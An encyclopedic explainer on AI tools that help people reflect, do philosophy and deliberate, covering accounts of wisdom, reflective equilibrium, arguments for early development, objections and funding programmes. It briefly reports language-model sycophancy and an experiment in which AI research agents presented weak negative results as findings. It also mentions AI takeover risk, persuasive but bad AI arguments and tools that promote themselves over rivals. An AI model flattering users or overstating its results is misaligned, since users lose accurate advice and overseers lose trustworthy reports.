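# AI tools for wisdom, reflection and philosophical deliberation

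## What are AI tools for wisdom and reflection?

AI tools for wisdom and reflection are computer systems that help people think about values, hard decisions and philosophical questions. Most run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Some tools question people about their reasons. Others find literature for philosophers, write philosophical arguments, or help groups work through disagreements.

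Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home. He lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. She begins by asking an AI what the local homes cost, how long the waiting lists are, and what help he could get if he stayed where he is. She is asking for information, and she can check the answers by calling the homes. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more polished version of this step in its catalogue of possible tools, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). Its "deep briefing" is an assistant that has the relevant facts ready for whatever decision a person faces.

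By now she is leaning towards the care home, so she sets out her argument and asks for the strongest objections. This is help with reasoning. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, so a plain request for criticism may produce only mild objections. *Hackathon categories*, a brief for programmers at a prototype-building event, proposes a way round this for people who want comments on their writing. One prompt draws out the harshest critique the model can produce, and a second system, the "Honest Friend", passes the criticism on sympathetically without weakening it. The woman could use the same arrangement. Whether an objection is sound doesn't depend on whether she likes it, but she can't check its soundness with a telephone call.

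She has the facts and the objections but is still stuck, so she asks the AI to help her see what she cares about. Is it her father's safety, or her own wish to stop worrying at night? Would she feel differently if he had asked to go? This is reflection, because she is examining her own values, and most of the evidence has to come from her.

Then her brother rings and says their father should stay at home. A tool might also help the family deliberate together. The hackathon brief describes a "Crux Finder", which interviews two people separately, drafts an account of where they differ and what might explain it, takes the draft back to each of them, and repeats. The siblings might discover that they agree about the risk of another fall but disagree about whether their father would be lonely.

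One chatbot could do all of this in an afternoon, but the tasks are worth separating because success means something different in each. An AI that gets every fee right may be no use for reflection, and a conversation may leave the woman much clearer about her values without giving her any new facts. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for an independent correct answer against which they can check an output. The fees have a ground truth, and so does a forecast once the date has passed. Whether she should move her father may also have a right answer, but nobody has independent access to it to check her decision.

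### What "wisdom" means in this literature

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) surveys accounts that stress humility, open-mindedness and reflection, and finds wide agreement that a wise person understands how to live well. Robert Nozick lists what such a person understands, including the most important goals in life and the limits one has to accept. Valerie Tiberius holds that a wise person must also live a life they could sincerely endorse on reflection.

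People who want to build wise AI have mostly focused on a part of wisdom that they can describe as a skill. Two attempts to do this come from an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists Rudolf Laine and Thane Ruthenis as the top two prize-winners.

Laine's account depends on a distinction between two ways of solving a problem. In direct optimisation, a system searches through the available actions when it faces a situation x and picks the action y with the highest expected reward, r(x, y). A chess program that explores possible lines of play works this way, and it plays better when it has more computing power at the time of the move. In amortised optimisation, the system learns a rule from many past examples beforehand and then applies it to x, as a neural network does when it has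 learned from many games to output a good move immediately.

The past work can be other people's. Laine's favourite examples come from anthropology. Among the Fuegians, an indigenous people of South America, making an arrow takes fourteen steps, seven tools and six materials, and no single person invented the procedure or could have. Laine thinks wisdom is largely skill in using such inherited results (precedents, customs, proverbs, tools) to make something new, such as a plan.

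This explains rather well why wisdom tends to come with age, and why wise people often cannot say why they are right. Some traditional ways of preparing manioc, a root crop, remove a poison that does its harm over many years. Someone who tried a shortcut would notice nothing wrong until long afterwards, and the people who keep the custom may have no good explanation for it. But stored results can become outdated when conditions change, as Laine grants. "Look after your parents at home" may reflect the experience of generations who had larger families close by and shorter old ages, and nothing in the rule shows when it was formed. Laine also deliberately leaves out the ability to live a fulfilling life and the choice of good values, among other things, so a person can be wise in this sense and still be wicked.

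In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis begins with cases in which a clever argument goes wrong. Suppose someone with an early appointment is still reading a book at one in the morning. One more chapter will mean losing only fifteen minutes of sleep, which hardly matters. The argument seems just as good after the next chapter, and at 6:40 the person is still reading. If the same situation arises a week later, it is wise to close the book at once, because the reader now knows that following the argument can mean reading all night. Ruthenis generalises from examples like this to a procedure. After reaching a conclusion that seems right, a person considers what class of conclusions it belongs to and predicts how well conclusions of that class turn out.

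The essay also offers a notation. If X causes Y, a planner who wants Y works backwards to X, which Ruthenis writes as Y → X. Wisdom means predicting what will happen to someone who relies on that whole habit of thought, written (Y → X) → Y. The reader habitually reasons from "I want to be rested enough tomorrow" to "fifteen minutes more is fine", and wisdom would be predicting the result of that habit at 6:40. Ruthenis admits that parts of this are shaky, especially where the notation covers drawing inferences from observations instead of making plans.

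In one thought experiment, someone offers a committed pacifist a million dollars for each pill they take that makes them one per cent more willing to kill. Taking ten pills looks harmless, and the money could go to charity. But the person who decides about the eleventh pill will already be ten per cent more willing to kill, and may see no problem with taking twenty. Before taking any, the pacifist therefore has to predict what they will choose once the pills have changed them.

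Much then depends on choosing the right class. The woman's decision fits two classes, decisions made after a fright and decisions that families put off for too long, and these suggest opposite advice. Ruthenis accepts that these higher-level judgments can also be unwise, and that people often overuse the "outside view", the practice of judging a case by how similar cases went.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology and computer science to define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are those that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale ("incommensurable"), because the outcome would change what the person wants ("transformative"), or because nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities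 ("radically uncertain"). The care decision plausibly has all three features. There is no fixed rate for trading safety against independence, and a year of caring for her father at home might change what the daughter wants from her own life.

On this account, people cope with such problems using object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers. These include rules of thumb, stories that draw on experience and analogy, and formal procedures such as a medical risk score. There are many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" contradicts "he who hesitates is lost". A wise person therefore also needs metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones. These involve seeking missing information, choosing between strategies that disagree, and checking whether the result makes sense.

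One of the article's examples is Daphne, a leading cardiologist with a puzzling patient. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether anything unusual about the case makes his expertise less useful, then adopts his view. These steps depend more on metacognition than on cardiology, and Johnson and colleagues argue that current AI is weakest at this kind of metacognition. They cite findings that models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance. Their article is an opinion piece, and the claim rests on their reading of other people's studies.

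The three accounts would lead to different tools. A tool based on Laine's account would give the daughter the distilled experience of families who had faced the same choice. One based on Ruthenis's would point out that she is deciding in the week after a fall, and ask how her past decisions in such weeks have held up. One based on Johnson and colleagues' might ask whether anyone has talked to her father.

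Ruthenis thinks most wisdom is found in common sense, cultural norms and hunches, which is close to Laine's store of past results. The two differ over whether experience is strictly necessary. Ruthenis holds that a reasoner with enough computing power could derive wisdom from a good model of the domain, without any practice in it. Laine's arrow-makers are a reason to suspect that this would often take a great deal of computation.

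The accounts also differ over how to recognise success. One could in principle score Ruthenis's kind of wisdom against a long enough record of outcomes, because a prediction about how a way of thinking turns out can prove right or wrong. Johnson and colleagues think evaluators must judge the reasoning as well as the outcome, since an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Jason Swartwood, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that empirical research cannot by itself establish what wisdom is, because wisdom is a normative ideal. He is criticising how psychologists measure wisdom in people, but the objection applies at least as well to a benchmark for machines.

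### Considered judgment and reflective equilibrium

Designers of a tool for reflection need some idea of what good reflection arrives at. The standard answer in moral and political philosophy comes from John Rawls. It starts from considered judgments, which are views a person holds after weighing reasons and objections under good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarizes Rawls's conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision. A daughter deciding about her father's care lacks the ability if she knows nothing about his health. She lacks the opportunity if she has to decide at midnight, just after a call from the hospital. If she stands to inherit the money left after care home fees, her desire to make the right decision may be weaker than she thinks.

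Rawls also suggested setting aside judgments that a person makes with hesitation. Critics doubt that this is wise, because someone with far-right commitments may feel only a faint, uncertain pull towards equality, and discarding it at the outset would entrench those commitments. This dispute bears on whether a reflection assistant should pass over a user's hesitations or dwell on them.

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when they have adjusted their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Suppose the daughter once promised her father that he would never end up in a home, and she believes that people should keep their promises. She also judges, calmly, that it would be wrong to leave him alone if he began forgetting to turn off the gas. To resolve the conflict, she might amend the principle so that a promise binds unless keeping it would now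 harm the person who received it. Then she tests the new version on another case. If she had borrowed money from her father and he had since taken up gambling, the amended principle would apparently let her keep the money, which seems wrong to her. She might revise the principle again or decide, on further thought, that she was mistaken about the money. She keeps adjusting both until no important conflicts remain.

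In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, a person only tidies up the opinions she began with. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she considers the whole range of plausible principles and the arguments for and against them, and may change her mind completely. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process. An AI that can supply rival principles, awkward cases and objections with little effort might help people get further than they would alone, which is a large part of its appeal. But even an elegant theory doesn't change the equilibrium until the person accepts it.

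A person can meet all of Rawls's conditions for reflective equilibrium and still be completely confident in beliefs that are badly wrong. Some philosophers would therefore exclude unjustified beliefs at the start, but defenders of the method reply that deciding which beliefs are justified is part of the process. If an assistant helped someone with ugly values make those values consistent, it would bring that person closer to a narrow equilibrium, but few people would call that a success.

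### The kinds of tool

The tools fall into four kinds, according to whose thinking they serve and how much of it they take on:

- Reflection assistants help a person examine their own reasons and values, mainly by asking questions.
- Research assistants for philosophers search the literature, lay out arguments and look for objections, while the philosopher decides what to claim.
- Systems that do philosophy produce arguments, theories or whole papers themselves.
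- Aids to group deliberation help several people prepare for a discussion, find out where they disagree, or reach a decision.

The boundaries between these types of tool are blurry. The Crux Finder is an aid to group deliberation, but it mostly interviews people one at a time. An artificial moral adviser, an AI that advises a person on what is right, is a reflection assistant when it helps the person reason, but not when it gives a verdict.

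Ground truth is scarcest for systems that do philosophy. Ruthenis describes philosophical reasoning as the search for concepts that divide a confusing subject into parts that people can study separately, as when chemistry grew out of alchemy. But there is no settled metaphilosophy, meaning an account of what philosophy is and what makes its methods reliable. Ruthenis argues that without one, developers do not know how to train an AI for philosophy or how to tell whether it has succeeded.

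All four kinds are part of a wider group called AI for epistemics, which covers AI systems and tools meant to help people find out what is true and reason better. The most familiar examples are fact-checking and forecasting tools. Forethought sketches software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, software that traces a claim back to its origin, and a search box that returns probabilities as good as those of a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record of prediction. *Hackathon categories* includes a proposal to measure the precision of AI systems in "microlies", counting a blatant falsehood as one full lie and small departures from the truth as small fractions of a lie. These tools mostly deal with claims that somebody can eventually check, so they are easier to test than a reflection assistant.

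Many supporters of such tools want good ones in use before people must make the largest decisions about AI. This is an example of differential development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others so that protective or helpful ones come first. The argument for it depends partly on whether AI would become wise anyway. Ruthenis expects any AI that can plan over long periods in many domains to pursue wisdom, because wisdom is useful for planning. Johnson and colleagues are less sure, because typical training rewards a model's outputs rather than its reasoning and may therefore produce systems that copy wise people's decisions without the metacognition that led to them.

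### Reading the experiments

To test whether a tool improves thinking, researchers need to compare people who use it with people who don't, ideally assigning them at random so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants read about a real policy and then discussed it online in groups. Before the discussion, some reflected on the policy with an AI, some reflected using written instructions, and a control group watched a seven-minute video. Comparing the AI group with the control group tests AI-guided reflection against no structured reflection, while comparing it with the written-instructions group helps separate the effect of the AI from the effect of stopping to think. Researchers often report the size of such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by their pooled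 standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If one group averages 70 points and the other 65, and the pooled standard deviation is 10, d is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above roughly 69% of the lower group. However, a d of 0.5 in how prepared people say they feel is weaker evidence of better thinking than the same d in the quality of their arguments.

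## Why build them deliberately instead of waiting for general progress?

AI models improve every few months whether or not anyone is trying to make them wise. The daughter deciding about her father's care might get better advice from next year's chatbot than from any special tool a small team could build for her today, though by next year he may have fallen again. People who want to build these tools deliberately think that society as a whole is in much the same position. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

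1. Advanced AI will soon force people to make high-stakes choices, some of them hard to reverse.
2. How well those choices turn out depends on the quality of the thinking available to the people who make them.
3. AI improves fastest at tasks where someone can check the answers.
4. Answers about values and concepts are hard to check, so AI help with them may arrive too late unless someone works on it specifically.
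5. The tools that arrive first will shape which tools people trust later.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face consequential decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons of mass destruction or digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. They think people can't always leave such decisions to future AI. In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise expects "many crazy hard judgement calls". He adds that a tool that runs on AI models gets better as the models do, so its builders can help more just when events speed up.

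Owen Cotton-Barratt says in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) that people choose better when they understand the issues and have wise advice. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden roughly estimates how much better understanding could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Hardly any powerful people want AI to seize control, so he expects a takeover to come mostly from "unforced errors", in which people underestimate a real risk. If people had well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, he says, his own probability of a takeover would more than halve. This is one person's estimate, and it treats the danger as mainly a matter of mistaken belief. Better advice would do less to stop a company that understood the risk but carried on because it was racing its rivals.

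Finnveden is also the main source for the claim about timing. Nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse a problem, such as how to treat digital minds, before or after AI creates it. This weakens what he calls, in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), one of the best arguments against working on hard questions today, which is that AI can help solve them later. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point: at any given level of general cleverness, a system's capacity for wisdom could keep up or fall behind. Both show only that help might come late, which justifies some work now if the choices are as large as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe.

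One reason to build tools early, according to Finnveden, is that reputations take a long time to earn, so an institution that wants to be trusted many years from now may need to start building its record immediately. He also thinks the opportunity to agree on methods is temporary. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax, for example, might both accept a kind of AI analysis today because each side expects it to prove them right. Once the results go against one side, that side has a motive to call the analysis unreliable.

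The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Todd credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman, and Finnveden thanks Shulman for many of his own ideas.

### Does AI lag where answers are hard to check?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argued in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019) that deciding how to direct humanity's future means solving many philosophical problems. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he asked why almost nobody else was working on whether AI would be any good at philosophy. He described the positions of four people he knew. One was fairly sure of having an idea that would work but was too busy to publish it. Another expected the first advanced AI to make digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophical questions to those copies.

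Dai explains the difficulty most fully in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), which compares doing philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators at the time often drew people with four or six fingers, partly because hands take so many poses and occupy so little of most photographs. The problem was fixable because anyone can spot a sixth finger, developers can take more photographs of hands, and people understand how hands are put together. Good philosophy is also scarce in the training data, but nobody can produce more of it quickly, nobody has a good account of the principles behind it, and it is hard to tell whether a system is improving. AI might therefore become powerful, and people might begin to rely on it for their biggest questions, before anyone knows how to tell good philosophy from bad. Dai later added that AI had become much better at drawing hands, as his argument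 would predict for a problem with quick feedback.

One commenter replied that AI might pick up philosophical competence by default, from the existing literature and from human ratings of its answers. If it didn't, the commenter argued, people would notice and refuse to give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that AI might become good at making bad but persuasive philosophical arguments that people have no defence against. He also feared that people might use new technology to make their current values permanent. The comparison with mathematicians seems to me the weak point in the commenter's argument, because incompetence in mathematics is easy to expose.

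As of late 2026, the evidence mostly supports the claim that AI improves fastest where answers can be checked. The clearest case is mathematics, where a program called a proof checker can verify a formal proof line by line, and AI has now proved theorems that had gone unproved for decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

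Their main evidence is an experiment that all three worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six overall, both clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

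The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, though a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Machine-learning research is also quite different from moral philosophy.

The agents had usable feedback during the task, so a lack of it can't explain their poor work. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. A lack of feedback in training may explain why they hadn't learned what to do with criticism. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) similarly attributes AI's uneven abilities to missing training signals for mental functions that are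 hard to infer from behaviour, including metacognition. It reports that current benchmarks largely fail to measure these functions.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). Evolution did not select for solving philosophical puzzles, yet it produced a general ability to reason that lets people make some progress on them, and superintelligent AI might acquire philosophical ability in the same incidental way. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, but concedes that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent without correcting bad starting points. The essay also gives no date for such AI, so someone who accepts its argument could still worry that the help will come too late.

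### What changes when AI does the development work

If AI takes over more of research and software development, it could also build tools for thinking. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers what would then limit them. Two years earlier, the main constraint was model quality. Now many useful tools would probably work on existing models, and the larger problem is that nobody has put in the effort to build them. As AI supplies more of that effort, Forethought expects computing power, adoption and trust, and ground truth to matter more as constraints.

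Ground truth becomes more important as AI speeds up programming. Suppose a tool takes ninety days of programming and ten days of expert judgment about whether its answers are good. If AI makes the programming a hundred times faster, it takes less than a day, but the experts still need ten. Their judgment then accounts for about 92% of the time, up from 10%, and developers will be tempted to drop it or have another AI do the judging.

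Forethought applies the argument to three kinds of tool. Forecasting is the easiest, because predictions can be checked against what happens. Investors probably already want better forecasts, and a good track record would help win users. The most useful preparation may be to train models only on text written before a certain date. Researchers could then ask a model trained on nothing later than 2015 about the events of 2016 and score its answers immediately. Very long-range forecasts remain difficult, because researchers can't wait a century for the outcomes.

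A misinformation tracker that millions of people use to settle what is true has great influence, and may be very hard to replace even if it doesn't deserve their trust. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgment and knowledge of the subject, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Automation would make computing power the main requirement, which irresponsible organisations can buy just as easily. Forethought therefore sees a reason to start early on tools that outsiders can inspect.

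Conceptual research is the hardest of the three. Suppose an AI proposes a new distinction between kinds of consent, and philosophers find it illuminating. They may have learned something true, or they may only feel that they have. People are poor judges of this at the time, so developers who reward a system for answers that people find helpful could easily train it to persuade. Forethought suggests looking for ways to train a system against itself, as game-playing programs are trained, but only where there is some reason to expect the process to lead towards the truth. No one has yet said what would settle a dispute about consent in the way that the rules of chess decide who won.

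General progress in AI will probably produce good forecasting tools without deliberate effort. It is least likely to do the same for conceptual research, where people also know least about what to build. Developers could still prepare by collecting many human judgments about what wise decisions look like, or by recording the internal discussions of researchers whose work they hope to automate. These projects depend on people working at human speed, so extra AI labour later may not shorten them much.

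### The wisdom explosion

*Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (Chris Leong, 2024) proposes going much further than building a few tools, by aiming for a "wisdom explosion". This would be similar to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own intelligence and the improved AI makes further improvements, faster and faster. Leong prefers that it happen in a group of cooperating organisations, where people and AI advisers make each other wiser, rather than inside a single AI.

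Leong gives two main reasons for thinking this possible. First, wisdom makes it easier to gain more wisdom, because a wiser person is better at telling good advice from bad and at seeing which assumptions to question. Second, the wisest people aren't always the cleverest, so fairly weak models might be enough. Using weaker models would also be safer, because it would do less to advance AI's general capabilities. Reckless groups would be less likely to want wise AI, and would be worse at building it because their own judgment would be part of the system. If they succeeded anyway, they might realize that they had been foolish.

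The proposal assumes that wisdom can grow a long way without much growth in general ability. Leong admits that OpenAI's o1, a model that gains ability by reasoning for longer before it answers, made this less likely. The proposal also assumes that each gain in wisdom makes the next one easier by enough to keep the process going. If each round of advice improves people's judgment by half as much as the round before, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first, however many rounds there are. Leong grants that intelligence is easier to train because developers can use problems with known solutions, and replies that training wisdom only calls for more care. But the participants would have to recognise wiser advice when they got it, and Dai worries that they might not. For example, a group whose members agreed more each month could easily mistake that for growing wisdom.

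### Objections and replies

**Companies will build this anyway.** AI companies already have strong reasons to make their models more accurate and useful. Finnveden accepts this, so he favours "durable" work, which more computing power won't make unnecessary and which industry has no strong reason to do already. One of his examples is a series of experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to verify. This is a good reply, but it rules out a lot of work. For instance, a prompt that gets harsher criticism out of a chatbot may be useless once the next model criticises well without it. Forethought is more willing to release early versions that aren't very good, because they would make people familiar with such tools and show developers what goes wrong. This is compatible with Finnveden's position only if the habits people form with early tools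 last after those tools are replaced.

**The work would speed up dangerous capabilities.** Cotton-Barratt begins his answer to whether automating wisdom is just ordinary AI capabilities work with "Maybe!", and a system that plans wisely does also plan well. Finnveden responds by separating raising a model's underlying abilities from making better use of those it already has. He prefers the second because a hostile AI could use its hidden abilities in a takeover whether or not people had learned to use them. He also suspects, without being confident, that it is safer to advance AI's understanding of the world (forecasting, policy, philosophy) ahead of its ability to build new technology. His first distinction is useful, but methods for getting better strategic advice from a model would work for a weapons programme as well as for a safety regulator.

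**The tools could steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing**, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment. This can happen without hostile intent if developers optimise a system for a slightly wrong measure of good reasoning, and the error has more effect as the system improves. People might then hand the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are.

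Several people have suggested ways to guard against this. Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, is to train AIs that follow different rules of reasoning, some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. Developers would test which AIs do best on questions with known answers, then trust those AIs on questions whose answers are unknown. The plan could fail if ethics depends on having the right intuitions, because a good record in physics wouldn't show whether an AI has them. The same essay proposes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, and if small mistakes shrink from one generation to the next, when they might equally grow. In a September 2026 interview published by Forethought,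 Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

Finnveden proposes a more modest check, in which researchers let people talk to an AI about a topic and then test them on related questions. If people systematically do worse afterwards, the AI is probably misleading them. The method needs questions with known answers, so it could catch a tool that misleads people about crime rates but not one that misleads them about punishment. Forethought says it has no clear picture of what a full solution would look like.

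**The wrong tool could win lasting trust.** People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. A tool could therefore gain widespread trust early without deserving it and then keep it, perhaps by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Forethought calls this trust lock-in, and thinks the tool is more likely to be a mediocre product built for ordinary commercial reasons than one designed to manipulate people. Finnveden describes a similar risk for individuals. People might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which could be correct, and so never get the chance to change their minds.

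Forethought treats the risk of lock-in as a reason to build these tools rather than hold back. Some tool will come first anyway, and if the people who worry about lock-in don't build it, people who don't worry about it will. Forethought also wants outsiders to be able to audit how the tools work, so that disputes about which one to trust can be settled with evidence. Auditors can establish where a fact-checker got its facts, but they would find it much harder to establish that a reflection assistant had asked a grieving man the right questions.

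**Better tools could concentrate power.** Whoever has the best tools could use what they learn to gain money or political influence, then use that to stay ahead. Finnveden proposes giving AI companies, governments and opposition parties access at about the same time, so that each can act as a check on the others. This is in tension with another of Forethought's recommendations. Forethought wants to interest frontier AI companies, large philanthropic funders and governments in building the tools, because the best ones may need a lot of computing power, but some of these are the organisations whose advantage people might fear. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives publish evaluations of the tools that larger ones build. That would help the public avoid a misleading tool, but it wouldn't give an opposition party access to a good one that the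 government had kept for itself.

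## Who funds and builds these tools?

Only a few programmes have specifically funded AI that helps people think, and most are small. The largest had a budget of up to $10 million, but the funder began cutting it back less than three weeks after applications closed.

### Essays and prototypes

The essay competition that produced Laine's and Ruthenis's accounts of wisdom drew 90 entries in 2024 and paid out $25,000. AI Impacts divided $20,000 among the top four and gave ten runners-up $500 each. Laine won $7,000, Ruthenis $6,000 and Leong $4,000. Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for an essay on whether the field should simply build more datasets.

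The judges had reservations about the essays they were paying for. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, wanted work that clarified the concepts, reasoned soundly and had some connection to experiments or working software. He thought the essays met one to one and a half of these three criteria on average. The philosopher Bradford Saad became more convinced that a grand theory of how to automate philosophy would be extremely hard to find, but more hopeful about narrower projects, such as tests of how well AI reasons philosophically. The philosopher David Manley pointed out that an AI can improve human thinking without being wise itself. For example, one entrant had proposed an AI that would map philosophers' contributions.

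Stuhlmüller's company then hosted a hackathon in 2025 with Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. About 40 people took part, and three winners shared $10,000. Nine projects reached the judges. One was a program that looked for serious errors in published papers, which its makers tried on 100 of them. Another was a prompt that made GPT-4.5 argue back.

Another project was an app for making decisions. A language model suggests the options, the factors that matter, a weight for each factor and a score for each option on each factor. The app multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up. Suppose the daughter gives safety a weight of 5 and independence a weight of 3. The care home scores 8 for safety and 3 for independence, for a total of 49. Staying at home scores 4 and 9, for a total of 47. If she raises the weight on independence from 3 to 4, staying at home wins by 56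 to 52. The hard part is deciding how much independence matters, and she would need help with reflection to do that. The judges liked the app's layout, but its builder was apparently less impressed by the model's suggestions.

One of the opening speakers explained that prototypes had become very easy to build, because a programmer could paste a project description into an AI coding tool and soon have a working demonstration. The speaker thought it would be harder to find evidence that a tool improves anyone's thinking, and a short hackathon leaves no time to look for it.

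### The Future of Life Foundation

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps new projects and organisations get started, funded people's work through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The fellowship ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025, with a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each fellow received between $25,000 and $50,000, compared with a total prize fund of $25,000 for the essay competition. Fellows built pilot versions of tools for understanding complex situations or acting together, then presented them to possible funders.

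One of the organisers wrote in reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter that several of the projects were continuing, some with FLF's support, and that FLF had not decided whether to hold more fellowships. That is encouraging, but the return on the money is hard to judge without knowing how many projects stopped.

In 2026 FLF set aside about $200,000 for an Epistemic Case Study Competition, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and a deadline of 19 July. Entrants had to show how AI could turn many sources into a reliable body of knowledge that others could check and extend. FLF divides this work into three layers: taking in the sources, recording how their claims support or contradict one another, and helping the reader judge what to believe.

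FLF supplied three test cases. One is whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists regard this as settled, so the task is to find out what their confidence depends on. Another is whether eggs are good for people, which is vague enough that an investigator first has to work out what to ask.

The third is the origin of COVID-19, which two men debated in early 2024 for a stake of $100,000. After 15 hours of argument, both judges firmly concluded that the virus came from animals, not a laboratory. But FLF notes that six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave answers spread over 23 orders of magnitude. In a Bayesian analysis, a person starts with the odds between two explanations and, for each piece of evidence, multiplies them by how much better one explanation predicts it than the other. Two analysts who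 differed by a factor of ten on each of 23 pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, would end up that far apart. A good tool would show readers which pieces of evidence account for most of the gap. It might also reduce the advantage of a good memory, which the losing side, the company Rootclaim, partly blamed for its defeat.

FLF intends to use the best tools itself and thinks they could affect how it and others spend millions of dollars a year. It also estimated a 75% chance that a winner of $50,000 would be offered further paid work.

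At least one prize has gone to an existing project. In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (November 2026) reported winning the minimum award for HowTruthful, a website he had been developing for some time. Each page shows one statement, its truthfulness rating out of five, and arguments for and against it. Every argument has its own rating and page of arguments, so readers who doubt one can check the arguments beneath it, and continue until they are satisfied. Lewis says the prize had no conditions and that the contest gave him a clearer way to explain the site's purpose.

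### Coefficient Giving's larger plan

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, ran a *Request for Proposals* that closed in early February 2026. It planned to spend $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

About half of the request concerned forecasting, particularly forecasts that need judgment because there is too little data for a statistical model. The other half concerned "sound reasoning", and covered tools such as fact-checkers and argument analysers, along with research on whether AI models reason well. Coefficient Giving expected to fund more of the forecasting work because it had a clearer idea of what it wanted there.

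In its request, Coefficient Giving responded to the objection that companies will build such tools anyway. It agreed that companies would mostly stop their models from inventing court cases, because customers notice. But it expected many subtler errors and biases to remain, because they do little commercial harm, and it wanted to fund work on them. It also hoped that publishing how well each model reasons would lead companies to compete on the results. It considered whether its grants might speed up AI capabilities in general, and judged the risk acceptable because the sums were modest and the focus was on applications.

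On 25 February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, whose staff were evaluating the proposals. It said it would finish evaluating them but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason in either announcement and did not say how much the reduced round would pay out, so the $8–10 million is only what it originally planned to spend. Forecasting projects will now presumably have to compete with other work on AI risk. It may be harder to win funding for a fact-checker or argument analyser than for a forecasting system, since forecasting is the only one of these that the funder has said it will keep supporting.

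### Small grants for autonomy and free inquiry

The Cosmos Institute runs fellowships and seminars for technologists interested in philosophy, and makes many small grants. According to its *Cosmos Grants*, a typical award is between $1,000 and $10,000, and the recipient has 90 days to build a working prototype. One programme funds AI that supports human autonomy. Another, run jointly with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, offers $1 million, partly in computing credits, for AI for truth-seeking. The latest round closed on 26 July 2026. A third programme funds AI tools for academics in philosophy, the humanities and the social sciences, usually with up to about $5,000 each.

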